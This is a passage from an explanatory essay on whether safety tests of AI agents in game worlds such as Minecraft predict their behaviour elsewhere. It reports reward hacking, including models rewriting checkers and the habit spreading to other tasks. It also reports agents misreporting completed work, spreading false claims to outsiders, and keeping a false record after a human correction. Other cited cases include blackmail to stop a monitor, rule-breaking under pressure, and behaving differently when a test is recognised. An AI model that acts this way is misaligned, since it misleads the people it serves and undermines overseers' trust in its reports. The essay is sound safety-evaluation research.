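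In tests of grocery shopping, household robotics and programming, GOOD matched users' wishes better than agents without such a list. But the users were simulated, and a model did most of the scoring. Like AssistanceZero, GOOD tracks an uncertain goal, but it does so by prompting an existing model instead of using AssistanceZero's training method.

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) train a coding assistant to increase the user's *empowerment*, or ability to bring about the changes they want, instead of guessing the user's goal. They also train it to hand back control when an important decision comes up. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time, and it made 38% fewer suggestions.

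Other researchers study the theory in much smaller settings. *AssistanceZero* does not guarantee that its assistant is the best possible, whereas *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for learning near-optimal behaviour over repeated interactions. The running example in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) also involves building with blocks, but the human has only two possible target shapes.

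### Alignment MineTest and the off switch

A *corrigible* agent lets its operators correct it, update it or shut it down. *Alignment MineTest*, a project by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, aimed to demonstrate failures of corrigibility in ordinary reinforcement-learning agents and then develop ways to prevent them.

The project used Minetest, an open-source game engine similar to Minecraft. Minecraft's code is closed, and the research tools built on it depend on several layers of older software. Researchers can change Minetest's physics directly, and they planned to have several agents and people play together.

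EleutherAI built Minetester, a framework that sends rewards to an agent and synchronizes it with the game. It then trained an agent to chop wood. Standard reinforcement learning failed even at this, so the team held the dig key down permanently, removed most other actions and gave extra rewards for jumping and for being near a tree.

The team also examined the trained network. When they flipped an image horizontally, the agent's preferred turning direction flipped too. The agent still turned towards trees at night, when trees are brighter than their surroundings instead of darker, so it wasn't just following dark patches. One unit seemed to detect trees and influenced which way the agent turned. But the team couldn't fully explain the network, and they thought it would have been much harder to work out what the agent was doing if they hadn't known its training goal.

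EleutherAI's account ends with plans for better software, agents that learn a model of the world, and recordings of human players. It reports no experiment on corrigibility. A wood-chopping agent would have been a poor subject for one because its training involved no operator or off switch. To test whether an agent resists being stopped, researchers would need to add a way for someone to stop it, let it learn that being stopped reduces its reward, and give it a way to prevent this, such as walling itself in.

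EleutherAI chose a game partly because it wanted to study agents outside language modelling. Its project produced no method for making agents corrigible.

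## Are these agents representative of general agents?

EleutherAI's wood-chopping agent had no off switch to resist. A test can reveal a failure only if the agent and its situation have the features that make the failure possible. The representativeness claim mentions two such features, open actions and varied goals. At least seven others matter for safety:

| | Go engine | XLand agent | VPT | SIMA 2 | Argon coding agents | Office or software agent |
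|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action space | A free point on the board, or a pass | 2,100 combinations of moving, grabbing and using a gadget | Keys and mouse | Keys, mouse and speech | Programs in the game; command line, files and web search outside it | Any command, file or message |
| Source of goals | The rules of Go | A program | Videos of people, then a fixed reward | A user, or a model that sets tasks | One paragraph from the researchers | Users' requests, plus rules made by other people |
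| Length of task | One game | 2 minutes | 10 minutes | Seconds to minutes; longer with guidance | 27 hours | Minutes to weeks |
| Prior knowledge of the world | The rules | Practice on millions of similar tasks | 70,000 hours of Minecraft video | Gemini's general training and recordings of play | A great deal about Minecraft and Mineflayer | Broad, but little about the particular company |
| Use of language | None | None (the goal arrives in code) | None | Follows instructions and replies | Chat, notes and programs | In nearly everything it does |
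| Other agents | One opponent | Co-players | Creatures run by the game | The user and game characters | Three teammates | Colleagues, customers and other AI agents |
| Access to its own scoring | Has the scoring rule | Has the goal but not the reward | None | Affects the screen that the scorer reads | Knows where the server keeps its records | Often writes the files that a reviewer checks |
| An overseer it could influence | None | None | None | The user | The Observer and the researchers | Managers, reviewers and users |
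| Real consequences | None | None | None | None in an offline game | Computing costs | Money, data and other people's work |

VPT has a much wider range of actions and goals than the Go engine, but the two hardly differ in the bottom three rows. VPT uses a keyboard and mouse, as an office worker does, but it has nobody to mislead. Only the agents that use language have overseers. SIMA 2 talks to its user, and in some of its training a model scores it based on what its screen shows, so it could in principle influence both the user and the model.

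### Three positions

The case for game worlds rests mainly on the upper rows. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) recommends studying whether people can control inventive AI systems in "low-stakes but representative systems", before any system can produce general AI. Faldor and colleagues make a similar case for Minecraft. To beat the game, agents must work as a team, recover from failure and pursue a goal for more than a day, all of which they also need to do for real work. Researchers can watch every step in the game before they trust agents with real tasks.

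This is a good argument about skills, but misconduct also needs an opportunity. An agent can't overcharge a customer in a world without customers.

The opposing view is that games leave out what makes general agents dangerous, such as real people, money and access to computers, so researchers learn more from real tasks. Some people add that real tasks reveal more about whether AI systems could take power from humans. Kozobarich gives good evidence for this view in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, though she doesn't argue against games. She followed the AI Village, where 27 agents work eight hours a day with their own computers, email and shared documents. Each goal lasts one to three weeks, and the agents often have no scoreboard to show when they have finished.

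In a project to reduce global poverty, the Village's agents built a website that checks people's eligibility for benefits and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite, probably automatic rejection, which the agents recorded as a sign of approval. By the end of the campaign, they were telling others that Heifer was using the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries.

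A Minecraft agent could not easily have made this mistake, which required a stranger's email, a goal with no clear end and outsiders who might believe the claim. But the agents also told falsehoods to real people, which a simulation would have prevented. Kozobarich describes the Village as closer to a field site than a controlled experiment. Nobody can rerun the campaign with a blunter rejection to see whether the claims still grow, and she does not report how often the agents made such claims.

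A third position is to compare the features one at a time without giving an overall verdict. This fits Togelius's remark that the real world is both harder and easier than games. NYU Tandon doesn't give his reasons, but the table suggests some for office work. Office work can be easier because a spreadsheet doesn't change while the agent thinks, whereas Minecraft's monsters keep attacking. It can also be harder, because a deleted customer database may be impossible to recover, whereas a player who drowns in Minecraft respawns.

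The third position is the most useful if researchers start from a particular failure and ask which features it needs. For example, they might want to know whether agents lose track of a safety rule during a long job. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that began deleting a user's emails after it compressed its working record to save space and lost the instruction to ask first. A test for this failure needs long tasks and an agent that compresses its memory. The Argon agents had long tasks, and they shorten their record when it grows too long, just as they do in software work. Minecraft would therefore be a good place to test whether a safety rule survives, though a poor one to test whether an agent hides a costly mistake from a client.

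### An open-ended world and an open-ended system

The word "open-ended" can make the first position look stronger than it is, because researchers also use it for something other than a world with many possible goals. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, apply it to any system that keeps producing things, such as designs, discoveries or new versions of an agent. An observer watches these things appear and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting what the system produces at time T, after seeing everything up to time t. The system is open-ended for that observer if it has two properties, where E is the average over chance:

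- **Novelty:** for any t and any later T, there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. An observer who stops learning will eventually meet something harder to predict.
- **Learnability:** whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. An observer who has watched for longer makes better predictions.

A screen of random static fails the novelty test, because an observer soon knows all there is to know about it.

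Hughes and colleagues class AlphaGo, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, as open-ended by this definition because it kept finding strategies during training that surprised experts and that they could learn from. They also class it as narrow. They count AdA, the later XLand agent, as open-ended for only about a month of training, after which novelty levelled off. Language models trained on a fixed body of data are general but not open-ended.

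An open world therefore doesn't by itself produce a general agent. VPT trained in one of the most open game worlds, but it can only play Minecraft. The Argon agents are general because of Gemini's training, and they would be just as general if Google DeepMind had set them to play Go.

Test results for an open-ended system may also stop applying once the system changes. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that the designer chooses only the incentives that drive the system, and the agents it produces can acquire different ones. Evolution favoured survival and reproduction, for example, but people use birth control. Sheth and colleagues argue that a system that passes a safety test may later produce something riskier.

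Among the game agents, this applies most clearly to SIMA 2, which can practise on tasks that another model sets. Test results for the current version may not hold for a version that has practised for months. The Argon agents also changed, although their underlying model didn't. They kept 42 helper functions running between programs and added to their notes throughout, so by the time they fought the dragon they had tools and rules they had lacked at the start.

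Sheth and colleagues accept that designers can allow freer exploration in games, where little is at stake, but they reject the argument that agents which cooperate well in a controlled setting will regulate themselves elsewhere. The Argon agents warned one another of danger and rescued one another's belongings, but all four shared a single goal and gained nothing by letting a teammate fail. Companies often give people conflicting goals, and will probably do the same with agents.

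Games make it easy to run one of the experiments that Ecoffet and colleagues proposed. Researchers run a system for a while, then split it into copies that make different random choices, and measure how far the copies diverge. The Minecraft server saved the Argon agents' world every five minutes. If researchers kept a save from just before the mass jump into the void, along with the agents' memories, they could restart from it many times and count how often the agents jumped again.

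### From the agent to the situation

Before language models, the main doubt about testing agents in games was whether they resembled a general agent. VPT and the XLand agents were separate networks, each trained for its own world, and a general agent would probably be a different kind of system. Now the same model can play a game and write a company's software, so the doubt is whether the two situations are similar enough for the model to behave the same way in both.

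The Argon agents fit this description well, since they kept their tools and general instructions from software work. Those general instructions included the ban on exploiting flaws. One therefore can't object to the Minecraft results on the grounds that the agent playing was different from the one that does software work.

SIMA 2 is only partly representative of general agents, because training on games changed the Gemini model it started from. If SIMA 2 carried out an order that it should have refused, the cause could be the original model, the extra training or the game. To investigate, researchers could give both models the order as plain text and compare their answers. Testing the original model in the game wouldn't easily settle the question, because it can barely play with the same controls.

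Although the Argon agent is the more relevant agent, SIMA 2's situation is more relevant to a study of how an agent treats its user. SIMA 2 takes instructions from a person who can correct it mid-task, whereas the Argon team played for 27 hours without human input.

Some failures occur in both kinds of setting. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a two-week trial in which Shapira and colleagues gave agents email, a chat service and a command line. In several cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task when the system's state showed that it had not. One of auratian's programs did the same in Minecraft. The resemblance is suggestive, but the survey gives no rate, and similar errors can have different causes.

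Even when the same model is used in both places, it may not behave the same way in each. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents office tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule. For example, an agent might have to make a payment that has one signature when the finance procedure requires two. The versions of each task differ only in how the agent learns of the rule. In one, the user states it in the instructions. In another, it appears only in a company document that the task refers to, and the work tools show that it applies.

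The researchers also compared ordinary runs with *persistent* ones, in which the software tells the agent not to stop until it has finished and sends it back to work up to six times if it stops early. Averaged over 12 openly available models, the agents broke the rule this often:

| Where the agent reads the rule | Ordinary runs | Persistent runs |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |
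| In a company document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

The agents had usually noticed the document rules they broke. A model judge examined 98 of the violations in persistent runs, and in 87 of them the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. Violation rates also varied widely between models. In those runs, GLM 5.3 broke 1.0% of the document rules and gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7%.

Moving a rule from one text to another therefore made violations five to seven times as common, with no change of model or task. This is a reason for caution about the Argon agents' good conduct, because the ban on exploiting flaws was in their instructions, where the models in this test were best at following rules. Lee and colleagues didn't test Gemini 4 Argon, and it may be as careful as GLM 5.3. But a Minecraft run without violations is weak evidence that it would follow a rule on page 40 of a company manual.

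The same model can also behave differently in different games. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested nine language models in social dilemmas, where the moral choice conflicts with the profitable one, and their morality scores differed markedly between types of game. Good behavior in one game is therefore not enough to conclude that an agent behaves well in games generally.

Unfinished-Bench also weakens a common argument for Minecraft, that researchers need a game to get an exact record. It simulates offices, and a program checks exactly whether the agent changed something it was supposed to leave alone. But its agents can't write to colleagues for permission, and the median persistent run takes only 41 tool calls. The Argon agents spent more than a day on one goal and negotiated with teammates throughout. Their work in Minecraft is more like a large office project in length and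 teamwork than the simulated office tasks are.

### What play permits

Games also allow behavior that work does not. Minecraft players kill animals for food, take the contents of village chests and look for quirks in the game to exploit. If an agent empties a villager's chest, that may show only that it knows how people play Minecraft, not that it would steal from a client's warehouse.

The same problem affects evidence about lying. The AI Village's agents once built a role-playing game in which each secretly rolled a virtual die every day. Any agent that rolled a one became a saboteur and had to slip a reference to an egg into the game's code without being caught. Claude Sonnet 4.5 admitted in a progress update that it was a saboteur, then denied having said so, even after another agent produced the log. A saboteur is supposed to avoid detection, so the denial is weak evidence that the model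 would lie to a user.

Other conduct in the same game is harder to excuse as play. The agents voted out a teammate called Claude Code after it had a technical failure. The next day, a human administrator confirmed that the failure was real, but the agents let the vote stand, and one of them recorded that Claude Code had falsely claimed to have problems. Playing a saboteur doesn't require an agent to keep a false record after a person has corrected it, so researchers can learn more from this conduct than from conduct that the role requires.

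### Giving the agent a rule to break

Researchers can also add a rule or a boundary that ordinary play doesn't override. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh et al., 2026) compared the same game with and without such an addition. Language models drive two tractors around a small grid to harvest corn. When an animal blocks the way, the tractor stops and the model chooses whether to drive over it without penalty or swerve, which usually uses two units of fuel. Rocks test whether the models understand the game, because hitting one uses ten units. The models avoided nearly all the rocks, so they understood the controls and the penalties.

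One version of the instructions says that the crew's score depends partly on whether it behaves morally, without defining the word or mentioning animals. The other version leaves this out. These are the shares of encounters in which some of the models drove over the animal:

| Model | With the moral instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
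| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (no reasoning mode) | 88.8% | 92.2% |

The right-hand column alone doesn't show that these models care nothing for animals, because the game told them that they could flatten anything except rocks "for free". DeepSeek V3.1's reasoning considered whether it was supposed to avoid animals and noted that the briefing mentioned no penalty. The model then drove over a pig. It seems to have treated the rules of the game as permission. Brazilek and colleagues draw a harsher conclusion, that a value a model sets aside so easily is a poor way to keep agents aligned. The figures are compatible with both readings, because a driver who doesn't care about pigs and one who thinks the game allows hitting them will make the same choice.

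The moral instruction also has problems as a test. Morality counted towards the score, so a model could spare a pig just to earn points. Adding four lines about how the tractor works weakened the instruction's effect, raising the share of animals driven over from about 3% to 18% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from about 4% to 39% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The instruction also made no significant difference to how much corn the models stole from a neighbour's field. They may have been less likely to see this as a moral choice because the game listed the neighbour's corn among the ordinary destinations, with no separate question about taking it.

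A specific boundary, like the kind Lee and colleagues use, would be easier to interpret than a general request to be moral. In a Minecraft version, the nearest iron might lie under a village. One group of agents would read in their instructions that the village is off limits, a second would find the same rule only in a file of local laws, and a third would have permission to dig there. Lee and colleagues include a condition like the third to find out whether an agent is too cautious to act. If the agents dug under the village only when they had permission, researchers would know that they had understood and respected the boundary. Researchers could find every violation in the server's list of broken blocks.

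Compliance with looser rules again takes more work to judge. *SafeMind* (2025), a test for language-model agents that plan physical tasks, states its safety constraints in plain language and uses GPT-4 to judge whether an agent kept them, because its developers found fixed rules unworkable for such varied instructions. Any test of a boundary, strict or loose, must also measure how much of the task the agent completes, because an agent that does nothing never crosses the boundary.

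## Does behaviour in a game predict behaviour elsewhere?

If an agent never digs under a forbidden village in Minecraft, most people will want to know whether it would also follow the rules at a bank or a software company. Those who argue that it would usually point out that the game resembles the work, since both involve long tasks that require tools and teamwork. These similarities are a reason to expect similar behaviour, but they don't establish it. Researchers can measure how well the game predicts behaviour at work by checking whether the models that break the most rules in the game also break the most rules at work.

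Psychologists have the same problem with personality questionnaires. A questionnaire about extraversion is useful only if people who score high on it also behave in a more extraverted way. Psychologists call this requirement *construct validity*, and *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) applies it to AI.

Behaviour in a game may not predict the behaviour of the systems people worry about most, for two reasons. A model may act differently in an office than in a game, even if it is equally capable in both. Today's agents may also act differently from superhuman ones, which would outperform people at nearly everything. Studying one of these differences provides little evidence about the other.

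### The closest thing to a comparison

No published study seems to have compared how the same models behave in a game world and in realistic agent tasks. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, come closest. They ran 12 models on four safety tests, none of which is a game. AgentHarm asks agents to carry out harmful requests. AgentDojo and InjecAgent hide malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. ODCV-Bench puts agents under pressure to meet a target by breaking legal, ethical or safety constraints. These are the unsafe rates for three of the models:

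| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |

Grok 4.20 was the worst model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench and the best on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues compared the full rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and averages about 0.25 for four unrelated rankings. For these four, it was 0.10. The value is low partly because ten of the 12 models scored zero on InjecAgent, so that test barely ranks them. But the rankings from the other three tests didn't agree either.

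The rankings were much more stable within AgentDojo. Models that fell for hidden instructions in banking tasks also tended to fall for them in travel and messaging tasks. A weakness for one kind of misconduct may therefore carry over between fields, even though it doesn't predict other kinds. If so, a Minecraft test of rule-breaking might predict rule-breaking in an office, but not whether the agent would obey a malicious email. However, AgentDojo's fields are all office-like, and they resemble each other much more than they resemble Minecraft.

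Tests of office work also have a validity problem. Li and colleagues surveyed 40 safety tests for agents and found that 34 run in simplified simulations and only one in a live setting. Nobody had checked the tests' results against records of real incidents. Even if a game and a simulated office ranked models in the same order, researchers would still need to show that results in the simulated office predict behaviour in real jobs.

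### Answers and actions

In many safety tests, researchers describe a situation to a language model and ask what it would do, but the model takes no action. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that these answers are unlikely to represent the behaviour of an agent built on the same model.

In one of Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's examples, a model reads in a questionnaire that its company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and must say whether it will. A working agent would have to learn of its replacement from an email, among unrelated details such as lunch plans and the fire safety policy. It would then have to think of copying itself without being prompted, write the commands, and deal with whatever happened next. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young acknowledge that their evidence is preliminary and that the question is still open.

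Their argument also applies to some games. They class MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures in which the model picks from a few listed choices, as a questionnaire. HarvestBench is fairly close to one too, because the model has to choose between driving over an animal and swerving. The Argon agents did much more for themselves in Minecraft, where they discovered facts by running programs and had no list of options to pick from.

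A questionnaire can predict an agent's conduct only if the answers carry over to a model that has tools and memory, and if behaviour carries over from one situation to another. Predicting conduct from the Argon run requires only the second assumption, because the model already had its working tools.

### Does a bad habit spread?

Researchers can also train a model to cheat at one task and see whether it starts cheating at others. If it does, its behaviour across the tasks must have something in common.

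In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues trained models on examples of harmless cheating, and the models went on to misbehave in unrelated ways. In one example task, described in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026), the model has to write a thank-you note and is told in the prompt that the grader will count phrases like "grateful", so it can get a high score by repeating them. Most of the training examples were deliberate cheating of this kind, so they may not represent what models pick up in ordinary training.

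*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies a more natural route, with a game as the training task. The player uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. The model can edit both the file that holds its answer and the file that checks it, so it can win either by solving the puzzle or by rewriting the checker to accept any answer. A separate calculation, hidden from the model during training, shows whether the answer is correct.

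Khalifa and colleagues collected about 15,600 passing solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2% were cheats that o4-mini had produced unprompted. The researchers trained smaller models to imitate the whole collection, then trained them further on the game with reinforcement learning. After this training, one of the smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheated in 96% of its games.

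The cheating carried over to HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Of this model's solutions that passed the visible tests, 3% cheated before any of this training and 38% did afterwards. The model had rewritten the checker in the number game, but on HumanEval it copied expected answers into its programs, which suggests that it had learned something more general than a single trick. When the researchers penalised cheating in the number game, the rate on HumanEval fell to as little as 15%.

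This is good evidence that behaviour can carry over from a game to other tasks. But the number game resembles programming, the models were small, and another model was used to classify which HumanEval solutions were cheats. Some models, including Llama 3.1-8B, also never started cheating in the number game, even after imitating the same solutions.

Khursheed and colleagues found a narrower effect. They trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on programming tasks that rewarded cheating. Its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on similar short programming problems, but only slightly on larger software tasks and the *School of Reward Hacks* prompts.

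Ordinary training can have a similar effect. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models in eight settings that they could exploit. In one, a customer service agent is supposed to give every customer a link for rating its work, but it can raise its ratings by withholding the link from angry customers. The paper compared four models with later versions that had learned to reason by reinforcement learning, mostly on tasks such as mathematics and programming. In all four cases, the later version exploited the settings more often, with relative increases of between 32% and 170%. The increase averaged 301% in the programming settings and 43% in the others.

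### When cheating becomes something worse

Training a model to cheat can also lead to more serious misconduct. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which the model could pass only by cheating, and gave it hints about how to cheat. The trained models then misbehaved more in tests of other misconduct, including one where a model could blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system and another where it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules.

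The effect almost disappeared when the instructions during training said that cheating was acceptable. The models still learned to cheat, but they misbehaved elsewhere about as little as models that had never learned to cheat. Whether cheating is allowed therefore seems to matter, as well as the cheating itself. An agent that learns to exploit a quirk in a game that openly allows it may be less likely to misbehave outside the game than one that learns to break the game's rules. This is a guess, because none of these studies trained an agent in an open-ended world.

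Giving models permission to cheat before they learned to do it didn't prevent misalignment. Jose and Stastny trained some models on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as useful and compatible with good behaviour. These models approved of cheating when questioned, but after learning to cheat they became more misaligned than the models that had never read the documents. A model's stated view of an exploit may therefore be a poor guide to how learning the exploit will change the model.

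A team at the UK's AI Security Institute also reproduced the spread from cheating to other misconduct in openly available models. They found some extreme examples, but did not find consistently high misalignment across training runs (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*).

These experiments make it unlikely that a model's behaviour in games is completely separate from its behaviour at work. Behaviour carries over most between similar tasks, and wider effects depend on the model, the training run and the instructions. But the researchers changed the models' conduct, so the experiments don't show whether the existing models that cheat most in games also cheat most at work.

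### Knowing that it is a test

A model might also behave well in a game because it has worked out that it is being tested. When researchers ask, leading models can distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use with accuracy well above chance, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). They mention being tested much less often when nobody asks. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites one of Anthropic's alignment tests, in which Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned it in roughly 9% of transcripts. The true rate of recognition could be higher, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

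Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites a 2025 experiment in which adding or removing remarks about being tested changed how often a model acted covertly. A 2026 experiment on openly available models found at most small effects on their answers. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the experiments used different models and suspecting a test may affect a decision to act covertly more than it affects an ordinary answer.

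A model's ability to recognise tests can also make safety improvements hard to interpret. *The Evaluation Differential* describes training by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety testing organisation, that reduced covert misbehaviour but also made models more aware of their situation. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from recognising tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give a verdict on one leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested.

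An agent in Minecraft can easily tell that it is in a game. It may believe that somebody is grading it, that nothing real is at stake, or both. The belief that nothing real is at stake can also affect behaviour outside games. Khursheed and colleagues mention an incident in which a Claude model kept attacking real targets after arguing that they were simulated. If a model relaxes its standards whenever it thinks the world is fake, its behaviour in games shows what it might do if it mistook a real setting for a simulated one.

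Researchers could test whether agents behave differently when they believe a game world is disposable by giving two groups of agents the same Minecraft task. One group would be told that the nearby houses belong to people who spent months building them, and the other that the world will be deleted in an hour. If the second group did far more damage, good conduct in a disposable world would be an unreliable guide to conduct elsewhere, but bad conduct there would also be less alarming.

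### A study that could measure the gap

The following design for comparing play with work is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Six models do a long job in Minecraft and another in a simulated office. Each job has a rule that would be convenient to break. In Minecraft, the nearest iron is under the protected village. In the office, the only money available immediately belongs to another department's budget. Researchers record how often each model breaks the rule:

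| Model | Minecraft | Rank | Office | Rank | Difference in rank, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 1 | 5% | 2 | 1 |
| B | 3% | 2 | 4% | 1 | 1 |
| C | 6% | 3 | 9% | 3 | 0 |
| D | 10% | 4 | 15% | 4 | 0 |
| E | 18% | 5 | 40% | 6 | 1 |
| F | 30% | 6 | 33% | 5 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, measures how well the two orders agree. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. With n models and a difference in rank of d for each,

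ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here the squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/210 ≈ 0.886. This is the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level in a two-sided test with six models. Six models can finish in 720 different orders, and 24 of those would produce a correlation at least this strong in either direction. If rankings in the game and the office were unrelated, the probability of such a correlation would therefore be 3.3%.

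Six models are still too few for a reliable result. If the squared differences added up to 6 instead of 4, ρ would fall to 0.829 and the probability would rise to 5.8%, so a slight change in the rankings could make the result non-significant. Even with ρ at 0.886, a standard approximation gives a range of about 0.25 to 0.99 for the true correlation. A moderately useful game test would also fail to reach significance most of the time with so few models. The six models may not even be six independent cases, because models from one company share much of their training.

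A larger study could use the existing office tests in *AM-BENCH* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), where agents work through an inbox of tasks in 35 simulated workplaces. Each agent discovers a threat, such as losing access to its tools, and an opportunity to protect itself through misconduct. Ten models each made 875 attempts, so a model that misbehaved 2% of the time would do so about 17 times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 hardly ever misbehaved, while Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so most often. Differences this large make models easier to rank. Using ten models also lowers the threshold for ρ to about 0.65.

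The two halves of the study would have to match in everything except the setting. Kirgis and colleagues warn that small changes in the prompt, the software around the model or the amount of text it may generate can reverse a reported result, so the tools should be as similar as the two settings allow. The rule should also appear in the same place in both, since Lee and colleagues found that models broke rules in company documents far more often than rules in their instructions. The kind of violation has to match as well. A low correlation could also come from measurement error, because AM-BENCH relies on a model judge, which can make mistakes, while a Minecraft server can count broken blocks exactly. Researchers should also record how much of each job the models complete, because a model that can't find the village has no chance to break a rule against digging under it.

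The rates could differ even if the correlation were high. In the invented results, model E breaks the rule more than twice as often in the office as in Minecraft. A company could use such a game to choose between models, but not to estimate how many violations to expect.

### Today's agents are not clearly superhuman

Even an excellent match between Minecraft and office work would come from agents of roughly today's ability. Go programs have beaten the best human players for years, but open-ended worlds don't yet offer a comparable example. The picture differs for speed, reliability and breadth:

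| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Four Argon agents killed the dragon in 27 hours, or about 109 player-hours | Median of 45 hours for the main story; record under seven minutes |
| Reliability | VPT made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games | 12% with the same goal and time limit |
| Breadth | SIMA 2 can do some tasks in games it never trained on, but adapts slowly | Newcomers learned the basics of a game within two or three tasks |

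Agents do better than human players at some steps, as VPT did at making iron pickaxes, but that doesn't mean they are better at the whole game.

Skill matters to safety evidence because it affects what an agent can do wrong. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues noticed that models not trained to reason often made too little progress in the harder settings to cheat. Li and colleagues describe the same problem in tests of office agents, which may look safe because they are incapable. A weak agent with a clean record can start to misbehave as it improves, even if its inclinations haven't changed.

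Oversight could also become harder if agents play better than people. Researchers understood the Argon team's tactics after reading the logs, partly because people already know how to kill the dragon. A superhuman player might do something whose purpose no expert could work out, even from a server log of every block it broke.

### What a trend in one world could show

Researchers could run each new model in the same world and plot its rule violations against its skill. This would show whether behaviour has so far improved or worsened as agents became more capable, and when new kinds of exploit first appeared. If violations of an exact rule became rarer in the server's record, it couldn't be because agents were hiding them better in their messages.

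The reported dragon kills don't form such a trend, because the agents had different tools, worlds and difficulty settings. Even in a fixed world, successive models differ in more than skill. A developer may have trained the newer one to follow rules better, or its training data may include descriptions of the test from the internet. Varying how much a single model reasons before it acts can reduce this problem. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues did this with six models, and all six exploited their settings more often at high reasoning effort than at low effort, although the difference was small for some. But each model exploited at least one setting less often when it reasoned more. An average over several worlds could hide reversals like these, and a single world might be one of the exceptions.

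A trend across tested agents cannot show how a more capable agent will behave. Suppose three successive models broke a rule in 8%, 4% and 2% of their games. The next might break it in 1%, or it might be the first able to tamper with the server that records violations. The world also stops revealing differences in skill once every model wins easily. Researchers would then need a harder world and would have to check again whether the same models behave the same way in both.
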